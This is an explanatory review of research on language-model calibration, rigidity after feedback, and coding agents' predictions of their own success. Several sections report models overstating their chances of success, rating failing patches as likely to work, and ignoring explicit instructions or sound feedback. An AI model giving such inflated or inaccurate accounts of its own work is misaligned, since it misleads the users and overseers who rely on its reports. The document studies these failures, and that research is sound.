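$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\;a(1-a)\;-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

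For A this is 0.04 + 0.21 − 0, and for C it is 0 + 0.21 − 0.06. A uniform shift changes only the miscalibration term.

A model can have a good Brier score and still be consistently overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been in a certain place on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103, but Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.1875 it would have averaged by guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

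### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. But the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 59% right, and nearly all were underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. The 9-point average gap therefore depends partly on the mix of questions, and the same models might have looked well calibrated on a test with more science trivia.

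The hard-easy effect can arise from sound reasoning. Moore and Healy explain it with a person who expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and afterwards has only a rough impression of how it went. Her best estimate is between the 5 she expected and that impression. If the impression is accurate on average and she gives it three quarters of the weight, she will estimate about 8 after scoring 9 and about 2 after scoring 1. She looks underconfident on the easy quiz and overconfident on the hard one, even though she has made the best use of what she knows. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her estimates for them stay closer to 5, and she will tend to think she beat the others on the easy quiz and lost to them on the hard one. Overestimation therefore tends to occur on hard tasks and overplacement on easy ones.

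That defence is much weaker when the difficulty is clear from the question. LifeEval, one of the six sets that Michael and colleagues used, was built to pose such questions. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Optimism about how long people live can't explain these gaps, because each range extends equally far above and below the guess.

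The average combines two groups of models with very different results. The five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% on LifeEval, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 was almost exactly 1. Most of the effect on this test therefore came from the chat models. The two groups also differ in size and age, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused the difference.

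Xu and colleagues found the same insensitivity with school, college and expert science questions. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered ten questions and then estimated its score, its accuracy was 88% on school biology and 24% on expert physics. Its calibration error rose from 11 points to 65 between the two, so its estimates had barely changed. When the model instead read the questions and estimated how many it could answer, without answering any, the error on expert physics dropped to 17 points. This method can also lower estimates too much. GPT-4o's average estimate on the short factual questions fell from 78% to 25%, below its accuracy of 36%, and LLaMA-3-70B's error on college biology, which was easy for it, rose from 5 points to 17.

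Newer models are not consistently overconfident, and one model's overconfidence can vary greatly between tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy when it distinguished AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering by agents, the same model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a gap of 51 points when a version of the model predicted whether it could resolve open mathematical conjectures, which a correction fitted on the portraits would not help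 to close.

Models also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident on the same task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the person who wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time with an average confidence of 15%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time with an average confidence of 43%.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

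Users normally ask how sure a model is just after it has answered, and asking then seems to raise the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one option presented as the answer, and asked how confident they were in it. The answer appeared in either the model's own turn or the user's. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

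The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how confidence was elicited. Affirmation bias would explain why the total exceeded 100% even for the user's answers, and apparent authorship raised it further.

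Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence, which reduced calibration error here and on mathematics and open-ended questions. The method is simple and probably useful. But three of the four options in the main test are wrong by design, so almost anything that lowers confidence would reduce the error. The researchers also found that the models' confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. Most of the gain therefore looks like the shift that repaired model A. The models may also have become slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones in cases where they rated a wrong answer near zero when it was presented as the user's.

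Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested discrimination directly. Six models read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to three writers, a male aged 17, a female aged 28 and a male aged 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and models often attributed it to one of the adults. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was correct, and the correlation was weak (0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between confidence and correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

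GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a model that is calibrated on average but whose confidence is uninformative. When the answers came with no description of their source, its average confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%, but its confidence did not indicate which matches were right.

With only three texts, though, Lee's correlations mostly reflect which text misled the models. Lee chose the texts because their style runs against stereotype. A model whose confidence is usually informative could easily be most confident about the text it gets wrong, which would be enough to make the correlation negative. Most of the models' confidence also varied little, which makes any relationship harder to detect. On the larger task of naming authors, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time when its confidence was 25% or more, compared with 17% overall. A current model's confidence can therefore carry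 a lot of information about correctness, so Lee's result shouldn't be read as a general finding.

### What a model represents and what it states

A model's stated confidence changes when it plays an expert or rates an answer as its own, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. This may be because models have better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys.

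Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy in the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Miao and Ungar had the models attempt each question 50 times, then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the share of correct attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked.

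The weights of the two probes pointed in directions nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a check in the appendix is more convincing. Deleting the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left 96–99% of the power to predict stated confidence. Deleting the ten that best predicted stated confidence left 72–96% of the power to predict accuracy, so there may be some overlap.

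Miao and Ungar could also change the model's stated confidence by adding a confidence direction to its activations. On mathematics problems, this raised Mistral-7B's average confidence from 65% to 99% or lowered it to 23%. When they used the accuracy probe to set how much of the direction to add for each question, the calibration error fell from 35 points to 3. Unlike a uniform shift, this correction uses information about the individual question.

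Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have accurate internal estimates of when they are likely to be wrong but fail to report them. The experiments support the weaker claim that the activations contain information about difficulty. The probe learned from answers that the researchers had graded, and it may be detecting features that hard questions share, such as their topic. The model may never have combined this information into an estimate of its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar also tested only fairly small models, on questions with checkable answers.

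Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers with high confidence, replaced each with the correct answer, and selected the cases where this made the confidence drop. They found that a small group of components in the middle and late layers caused most of the drop, and that this group was largely the same for different sets of questions.

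In a control experiment with Qwen, replacing the model's answer with a different wrong answer, or with an unrelated phrase, reduced its preference for high numbers about as much as replacing it with the correct answer did. This suggests that these components respond to whether the answer is the one the model chose, and little to whether it is correct. The result fits the higher confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for a model's own answers, although they changed the apparent author and Zhao and colleagues changed the answer. Because Zhao and colleagues selected cases where confidence dropped, their result doesn't show how common the mechanism is. They repeated part of the work on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but nobody has yet done so on a frontier model.

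In small models, at least part of the overconfidence seems to arise between the answer and the stated confidence. It can't all arise there, because token probabilities also exceeded accuracy in Kim and Kang's experiment with the original prompt. Whether training creates the components that Zhao and colleagues found is a separate question.

Weakening those components improves calibration, but it can reduce discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On a set of factual questions, a moderate intervention reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.063. A slightly stronger one reduced it to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161 between the two settings. The answers were already fixed, so accuracy can't have changed, and the stronger intervention had probably reduced discrimination. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration map fitted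 to graded answers, reduced the calibration error to 0.008 on the same kind of questions without changing the model's internals.

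## Rigidity as too little response to evidence or feedback

Rigidity is changing a belief, answer or action too little, or in the wrong direction, after informative evidence or correct feedback. The evidence must be informative because a model is sometimes right to keep its answer. A well-calibrated model can still be rigid. For example, it may keep giving a probability of 70% after a report that should have halved it.

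Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user replies, "Are you sure?" If this user asks that just as often after right answers as after wrong ones, the reply has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the model's belief shouldn't change and switching to Sydney would be an error. Atwell and colleagues judge deference to users by the same standard. But if the user is a geography teacher who only queries mistakes, the same question is strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

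Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, list four requirements: supporting evidence should raise a model's confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged, and strong support should raise it more than weak support. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with different passages attached. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 85% with no passage, 94% with a correct explanation, 83% with a false one and 71% with a passage that belonged to another question. The unrelated passage should have had no effect, but it had the largest. GPT-4o's confidence also fell after irrelevant passages, by 3 to 6 points. A test that rewarded models for any change in confidence would have counted these drops as successes.

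The figures for false explanations are harder to interpret because they record GPT-3.5's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57% with the false explanations, so some of its answers must have changed. A model that switches to a false answer with 85% confidence has responded strongly to the explanation, but its average confidence hardly changes. A cleaner test would compare the probability the model gives to one fixed claim before and after it sees the evidence.

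Rigidity takes at least four forms, and each needs a different test. The table illustrates them with the coding agent from earlier, which gave a 70% chance that a bug was in the login code.

| Form | What the agent does | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Under-updating | Lowers its belief from 70% to 60% when the evidence warrants 37% | The likelihood ratio of the evidence |
| Belief entrenchment | Tends to end higher whenever it starts high, and lower whenever it starts low | Beliefs before and after on many questions |
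| Perseveration | Submits a patch that has already failed | A record of failed attempts |
| Reverting to a familiar method | Uses its usual library after the user has forbidden it | An instruction that rules out the usual method |

A belief can also change while behaviour doesn't. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games that required inferring something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or cards. They then used linear probes to estimate the hidden fact from the models' activations. Acting optimally on those estimates would have earned the models more in about 95% of games. The models' moves therefore understate how much information they had picked up about their opponents.

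### The update ratio

For under-updating, the natural measure is the change in log-odds that the model makes, divided by the change that Bayes' rule requires. If the belief goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and the evidence has likelihood ratio LR, then:

$$\text{update ratio}=\frac{\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{\log \mathrm{LR}}$$

The coding agent started at 70%, and the failed test had a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If the agent goes to 60%, its log-odds fall from 0.847 to 0.405, a change of −0.442. The required change is log(1/4), or −1.386, so the update ratio is 0.32 and the agent has moved about a third as far as it should. An agent that stays at 70% scores 0, one that drops to 5% scores 2.7, and one that rises to 80% scores −0.39.

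When the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the update ratio is undefined. Pressure without evidence therefore needs a separate test, in which any change in the stated probability is an error. The update ratio is also unreliable when evidence is weak, because the denominator is small and a little noise in the stated probabilities can make the ratio very large.

Imran and colleagues avoided much of that noise by fitting a line to many updates. The line's slope is a kind of average update ratio, measuring how far beliefs move for a given strength of evidence. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across ten base models and was highest for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The correlation between actual and required changes, which measures how closely the evidence determines the movement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.74.

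Evaluators need to measure both the size of a model's belief updates and their correlation with the correct updates, as a study of poker shows. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games and compared them with Bayesian calculations that took account of the opponent's actions. The model's updates were 3 to 6 times too large, but their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

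A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If "3 to 6 times" describes the spreads, the poker player's slope is between about 0.2 and 0.4, which overlaps with the slopes of Imran and colleagues' base models. But the base models updated too little, in roughly the right direction, while the poker player updated far too much, in directions almost unrelated to the evidence. Tripling every update would bring the base models closer to Bayes' rule but make the poker player much worse.

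Ilanyan and Jain call the pattern "belief inertia" because the size of the updates hardly depends on the strength of the evidence. The name is misleading, since the beliefs change a lot and the pattern clearly isn't under-updating. It counts as rigidity under the definition used here only because the changes are misdirected. Some of the movement may also be noise, since a model can give two different numbers when asked the same question twice. A control that repeated each question with no new cards or bets would show how much of the movement this explains. Some of the error also came from the model misjudging how common different hands are. It gave the weakest category of hands a 17% probability, when the correct figure was 66%.

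How much a model updates can also change during a long interaction. Sobotka and colleagues found that in repeated two-player games, the beliefs the probes read from Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. A test that stopped after a few rounds would miss the later under-updating.

### Belief entrenchment and the Martingale Score

For most real questions, nobody knows the likelihood ratio of the evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing this ratio by using the fact that a rational Bayesian forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because a forecaster who expects to become more confident should already be more confident.

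Suppose the coding agent's test fails 20% of the time if the bug is in the login code and 80% of the time if it is elsewhere. If the agent is 70% confident that the bug is in the login code, it should expect a failure with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38%. A failure would lower its confidence to 37%, and a pass, with probability 62%, would raise it to 90%. The average of those two values, weighted by the probability of each result, is 70%, the same as the agent's confidence before the test.

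He and colleagues test for this by regressing the change in belief on the prior belief, across many questions:

$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the fitted line is flat and *M* is 0. A positive *M* means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise, which is the pattern of entrenchment. For example, if *M* is 0.1 and the line crosses zero at 50%, beliefs that start at 80% rise by 3 points on average and beliefs that start at 20% fall by 3.

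The experiments used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They received no special instructions, instructions to question their own views, or instructions to argue only for what they already believed.

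In step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are per reasoning step, so small shifts can add up over a long chain. In debate, none of the 18 scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but all 18 scores for paper decisions were positive. Telling models to question their views made almost no difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions.

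A positive slope may sometimes reflect an improvement. If a model's first guesses are too close to 50%, and reasoning moves them from 60% to a justified 80% and from 40% to a justified 20%, the slope is positive and the forecasts are better. He and colleagues' accuracy data suggest that this wasn't usually what happened. On forecasts, combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, and at a slope of 0.04 the forecasts were typically worse than answering 50% every time.

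A bigger problem is that the beliefs came from a judge, GPT-4o. It read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step, under instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore measures how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's estimate, which may differ from how it changed the estimate of the model that wrote it. Other judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, so the ratings aren't peculiar to one judge, but one-sided text might sway any reader. Oddly, all three negative scores came from models instructed to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

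The Martingale Score also can't detect the simplest kind of rigidity. A model that never changes its beliefs has a change of zero on every question, so it scores 0, the same as a perfect Bayesian. A model that under-updates, moving half as far as it should, can also score 0. Suppose the coding agent's 70% is well calibrated, but its belief falls by 17 points after a failed test, when it should fall by 33, and rises by 10 after a pass, when it should rise by 20. The falls and rises still average out, so its starting belief still doesn't predict its next change. He and colleagues studied only how models' own reasoning affected their beliefs, and left the response to new outside evidence for later work.

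### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

Perseveration is easier to measure because the evaluator only needs to know that an answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal conditions for correcting their mistakes. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the error, with access to the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution. A filter stopped the feedback from revealing the answer. The model then saw all its previous attempts with the feedback on each and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions.

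Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated for a model that used all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its gap is roughly five to eight problems.

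Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude still made at the end. Depending on the question set and the version of Claude, it labelled 62.8% to 100% of them as feedback resistance, meaning that the feedback was sound but Claude failed to incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of the errors they checked.

The word "resistance" suggests unwillingness, but a model may also fail because it can't apply the feedback. The instructions to o4-mini included separate labels for problems that were impossible or too complicated for the model being tested. The published results have only three headings: resistance, poor feedback and other. Either o4-mini rarely chose those separate labels or the cases appear under another heading. On AIME, o4-mini classed every remaining error by both versions of Claude as resistance, but some of those competition problems were probably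 too difficult for them.

Two multiplication tests provide better evidence of inability. With five-digit decimal numbers, both versions of Claude reached nearly perfect accuracy after feedback. With base-16 numbers, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, although the feedback could include the intermediate products and left out only the final sum. Rigidity is unlikely to prevent improvement in base 16 but not in base 10, so the models probably couldn't do the base-16 arithmetic reliably even with help.

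Results on multiple-choice questions do suggest rigidity, because a model needs no knowledge to stop choosing an option that has failed. With four options, a model that crossed off each wrong one would succeed by the fourth attempt. Yet Llama 4 Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, still hadn't solved about 14% of the GPQA questions after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that models often kept returning to the same one or two options. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and it chose wheat again after long feedback hinting that a different crop came first. The feedback included no fact that would identify the right crop, but it was clear enough to rule out wheat.

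Jiang and colleagues also tried to prevent repetition. They had two Llama 4 models generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed and picked at random from the rest. If no new answers remained, they picked an old one. Accuracy improved on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the attainable level. The result on open questions is consistent with the models sometimes repeating themselves and sometimes being unable to find the right answer at all. The researchers found no consistent link with the models' initial confidence.

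The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one model never solved, only one went unsolved by all three. Impossible problems or useless feedback are therefore unlikely to explain the failures. But a problem that one model can solve may still be beyond another, so the result doesn't settle whether a given model was unable to use the feedback or could have used it but didn't.

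### Repeating a failed tool call

Agents can also repeat an action for a reason that has little to do with belief. They act through tool calls, which are written commands to do things such as look up a contact or create a calendar event. When a call fails, the software that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript so that the agent can avoid repeating the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how probable the failed call was before and after this record appeared, in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

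The record made all six models *more* likely to repeat the call. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in 0% before it. The rates after the failure were 43%, 41% and 27% for three SmolLM2 models, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. Even in those last two, the probability of the failed call relative to three alternatives rose from about 1% to between 25% and 30%.

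To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. The failed call's mere presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, and in these models the copying far outweighed any effect of the error message. The correct call also became more probable, since it usually differed from the failed one by only a name or a value, but the failed call's probability rose much more.

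Neither longer, more helpful error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed how often models repeated them. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure cut exact repeats to 2% or less in every model. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well, which supports the explanation that the models were copying the text of the failed call.

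None of the models was repeating its own choice here, because Gumaan wrote the failing calls and no model would have produced them as its most probable output beforehand. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 tasks, and 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting each failure from the transcript raised the figure to 80%. The model always chose its most probable output, so it made the same mistake again when the deletion returned the transcript to its earlier state. Blocking the exact text of failed actions reduced repeats to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks.

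Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger models, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to how often current coding agents repeat themselves. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement is still a useful control when a larger agent seems rigid. If the agent repeats the call just as often, copying is a likely explanation.

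### Familiar methods that override instructions

A model can also ignore a condition that was clear from the start. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual method gives the wrong answer, producing 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles. The original Fibonacci puzzle is to work out how a rabbit population grows when each pair keeps breeding. In one altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One reasoning model treated this as temporary infertility and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typing error.

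A model could have answered wrongly because it overlooked the unusual condition. Jang and colleagues therefore had a judge model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response showed an understanding of the condition, and calculated accuracy only for responses that did. The table shows the results for four models that can run with reasoning on or off.

| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | Altered AIME, reasoning off | Altered AIME, reasoning on |
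|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% |

The filter means that each comparison involves somewhat different sets of responses, but it doesn't create the effect. Qwen3-32B's accuracy over all its responses to the puzzles still fell from 68% to 37% when reasoning was on. The effect varies widely between models, though. It is very large for the Qwen models, while Gemini's accuracy on the puzzles and Claude's on the altered AIME problems hardly changed. Jang and colleagues don't identify which part of training is responsible when reasoning does make a model rigid.

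When a question matches a famous puzzle except for one strange word, a model can reasonably suspect a typing error, since the user may well have made one. To test whether this suspicion explained the rigidity, Jang and colleagues added text stating that the problem had no errors and that the model must follow it as written. They conclude that the rigidity persisted. But on the altered AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, compared with 45% when reasoning was off. The margins of error are about 7 or 8 points, so it is uncertain how much of the effect suspicion explains, but it may be more than they suggest.

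Making Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning also helped on the altered AIME problems, where its accuracy rose from 33% to 54%, but its accuracy on the original AIME problems fell from 75% to 31%. The longer reasoning led the model back to familiar methods, but the model also needed it to solve the original problems.

A model can reason at length without being rigid. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, distinguish a model that forces a problem into a familiar template from one that keeps rechecking a solution it already has. In their example, Alice guesses the colour of a card she already knows is red, and the model must give the expected number of correct guesses, which is 1. One response reached this answer after more than 13,000 tokens of repeated checks, which was inefficient but kept to the question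 as stated. Another got the answer wrong because it assumed a full deck of 52 cards, although the question described only one card.

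## Predictions of a model's own success

When coding agents are asked beforehand how likely they are to finish a job, their estimates are usually too high, for at least four possible reasons. The error could be optimism, since success is what the user wants. The agent may overestimate its own chances while judging other agents fairly. Affirmation bias would also raise the estimate if the question is worded in terms of success, as in "Will you succeed?" Finally, an agent that expects to succeed and is too sure of its expectations (overprecision) might say 90% where it should say 65%. Ignorance can look similar, since an agent that answers 50% for every job will seem 30 points overconfident if it finishes only 20% of them.

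### Estimates before, during and after the work

In a study published in February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that average 107 lines across four files. For each of three models, one agent did the work, and separate agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The estimators could read files but couldn't change or run anything. Some saw only the task, some read the working agent's progress partway through, and some reviewed the finished patch. The table shows their average estimates.

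| Model | Before the work | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch | Finished patch, looking for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

The errors were mainly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches were below 30%. Ignorance can't explain all of this, because an estimator with no information would have answered about 50%. Overprecision alone can't explain it either, because most patches failed, and an estimator with a roughly correct view but too much confidence in it would have given numbers too close to 0.

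Self-flattery is also an unlikely explanation for the results on finished patches, because the reviewers were assessing another agent's work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this further by having two models review each other's patches as well as their own, with a sample of only 25. GPT gave GPT patches 74% and Gemini patches 51%, while Gemini gave Gemini patches 72% and GPT patches 91%. The researchers describe this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. A simpler reading is that both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is reasonable because those passed more often on the full set of tasks. On average, the two reviewers gave their own patches 73% and the other model's 71%.

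The remaining explanations are optimism, affirmation bias, or simply that a finished patch looks convincing. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimator given only the task put the chance of success at 45%, on the grounds that an agent might not find the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer was shown tidy code and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. In all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of differences this small.

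The bug-finding prompt tests how much of the error comes from the way the reviewer approaches the patch. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for working and failing patches, which could mean that the ordinary wording had pushed all the estimates up or that the new wording pushed them all down. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for working ones, raising its discrimination score from 0.51 to 0.57. Claude's fell by 16 and 8 points, raising its score from 0.55 to 0.64. These two reviewers had probably been missing flaws that they were able to find. In one case, the estimate for a one-line fix to a library catalogue was 85% in an ordinary review but 25% in a bug-finding review, which identified that another function would drop the new field from the output. The patch did fail. However, the improvement in discrimination may be due to chance, and the average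 estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high.

During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%, which is below its actual success rate. A reviewer of the finished patch then estimated 61%. Estimates fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, so they were not rigid. But the falling estimates gave almost no information about the outcome, because the averages for runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed stayed within 5 points of each other. The only statistically significant link between the size of the drop and the outcome was that Claude's estimates fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini did somewhat better, as its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first checkpoint and the last. A fall that happens in nearly every run is also predictable, so a rational forecaster would have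 started with a lower estimate.

An agent's stated confidence during a task may predict success less well than the number of steps it has taken. Hathidara compared repeated attempts at the same household task by a small agent (7 billion parameters) before any confidence training. Stated confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with a score of 0.65, while the number of steps taken so far scored 0.75 on its own.

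### Predictions before an attempt, and after failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one try, before attempting it. They warned the models that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Among the Claude models, the newer and more capable ones were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The results date from December 2025, and the newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off so that they couldn't solve the task before predicting.

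The model gave these estimates before writing anything, so the appearance of a finished answer can't have raised them. The warning also makes politeness or salesmanship a less likely explanation. But the question is phrased in terms of success, success is a good outcome, and the model is predicting its own performance, so the experiment can't separate affirmation bias, optimism and overestimation of oneself.

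In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success on each offer, then accepted or declined. Barkan and colleagues mixed tasks that all the models could solve with tasks that all of them failed, so that each offer had a 50% chance of being solvable. A model that answered 50% out of ignorance would therefore have been right on average, and overprecision that was equally strong in both directions would have cancelled out. Yet every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even at the ninth offer, so the models leaned towards predicting success in a way that neither explanation accounts for.

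The models responded differently to their failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and its acceptance rate a great deal, reaching the ideal rate of about half by the fifth offer, and it began to make money. It accepted fewer tasks but was no better at picking the solvable ones. Models were instructed to treat an accepted job that failed as a sign of overconfidence, which may partly explain Sonnet's improvement.

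The experiment doesn't quite establish that GPT-4.1 is rigid, although it looks that way, because Barkan and colleagues didn't measure how much evidence the starting estimates represented. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80% and then sees four successes and four failures. If the starting estimate carries as much weight as eight earlier results, the new estimate should be 65%. If it carries as much weight as a hundred, the new estimate should be 78%. A small change could therefore be too small or about right.

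The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities: they tended to accept jobs when their estimated chance of success was above some threshold and decline them when it was below. The thresholds implied some aversion to risk. These choices were sensible given the models' estimates, but the estimates were too high.

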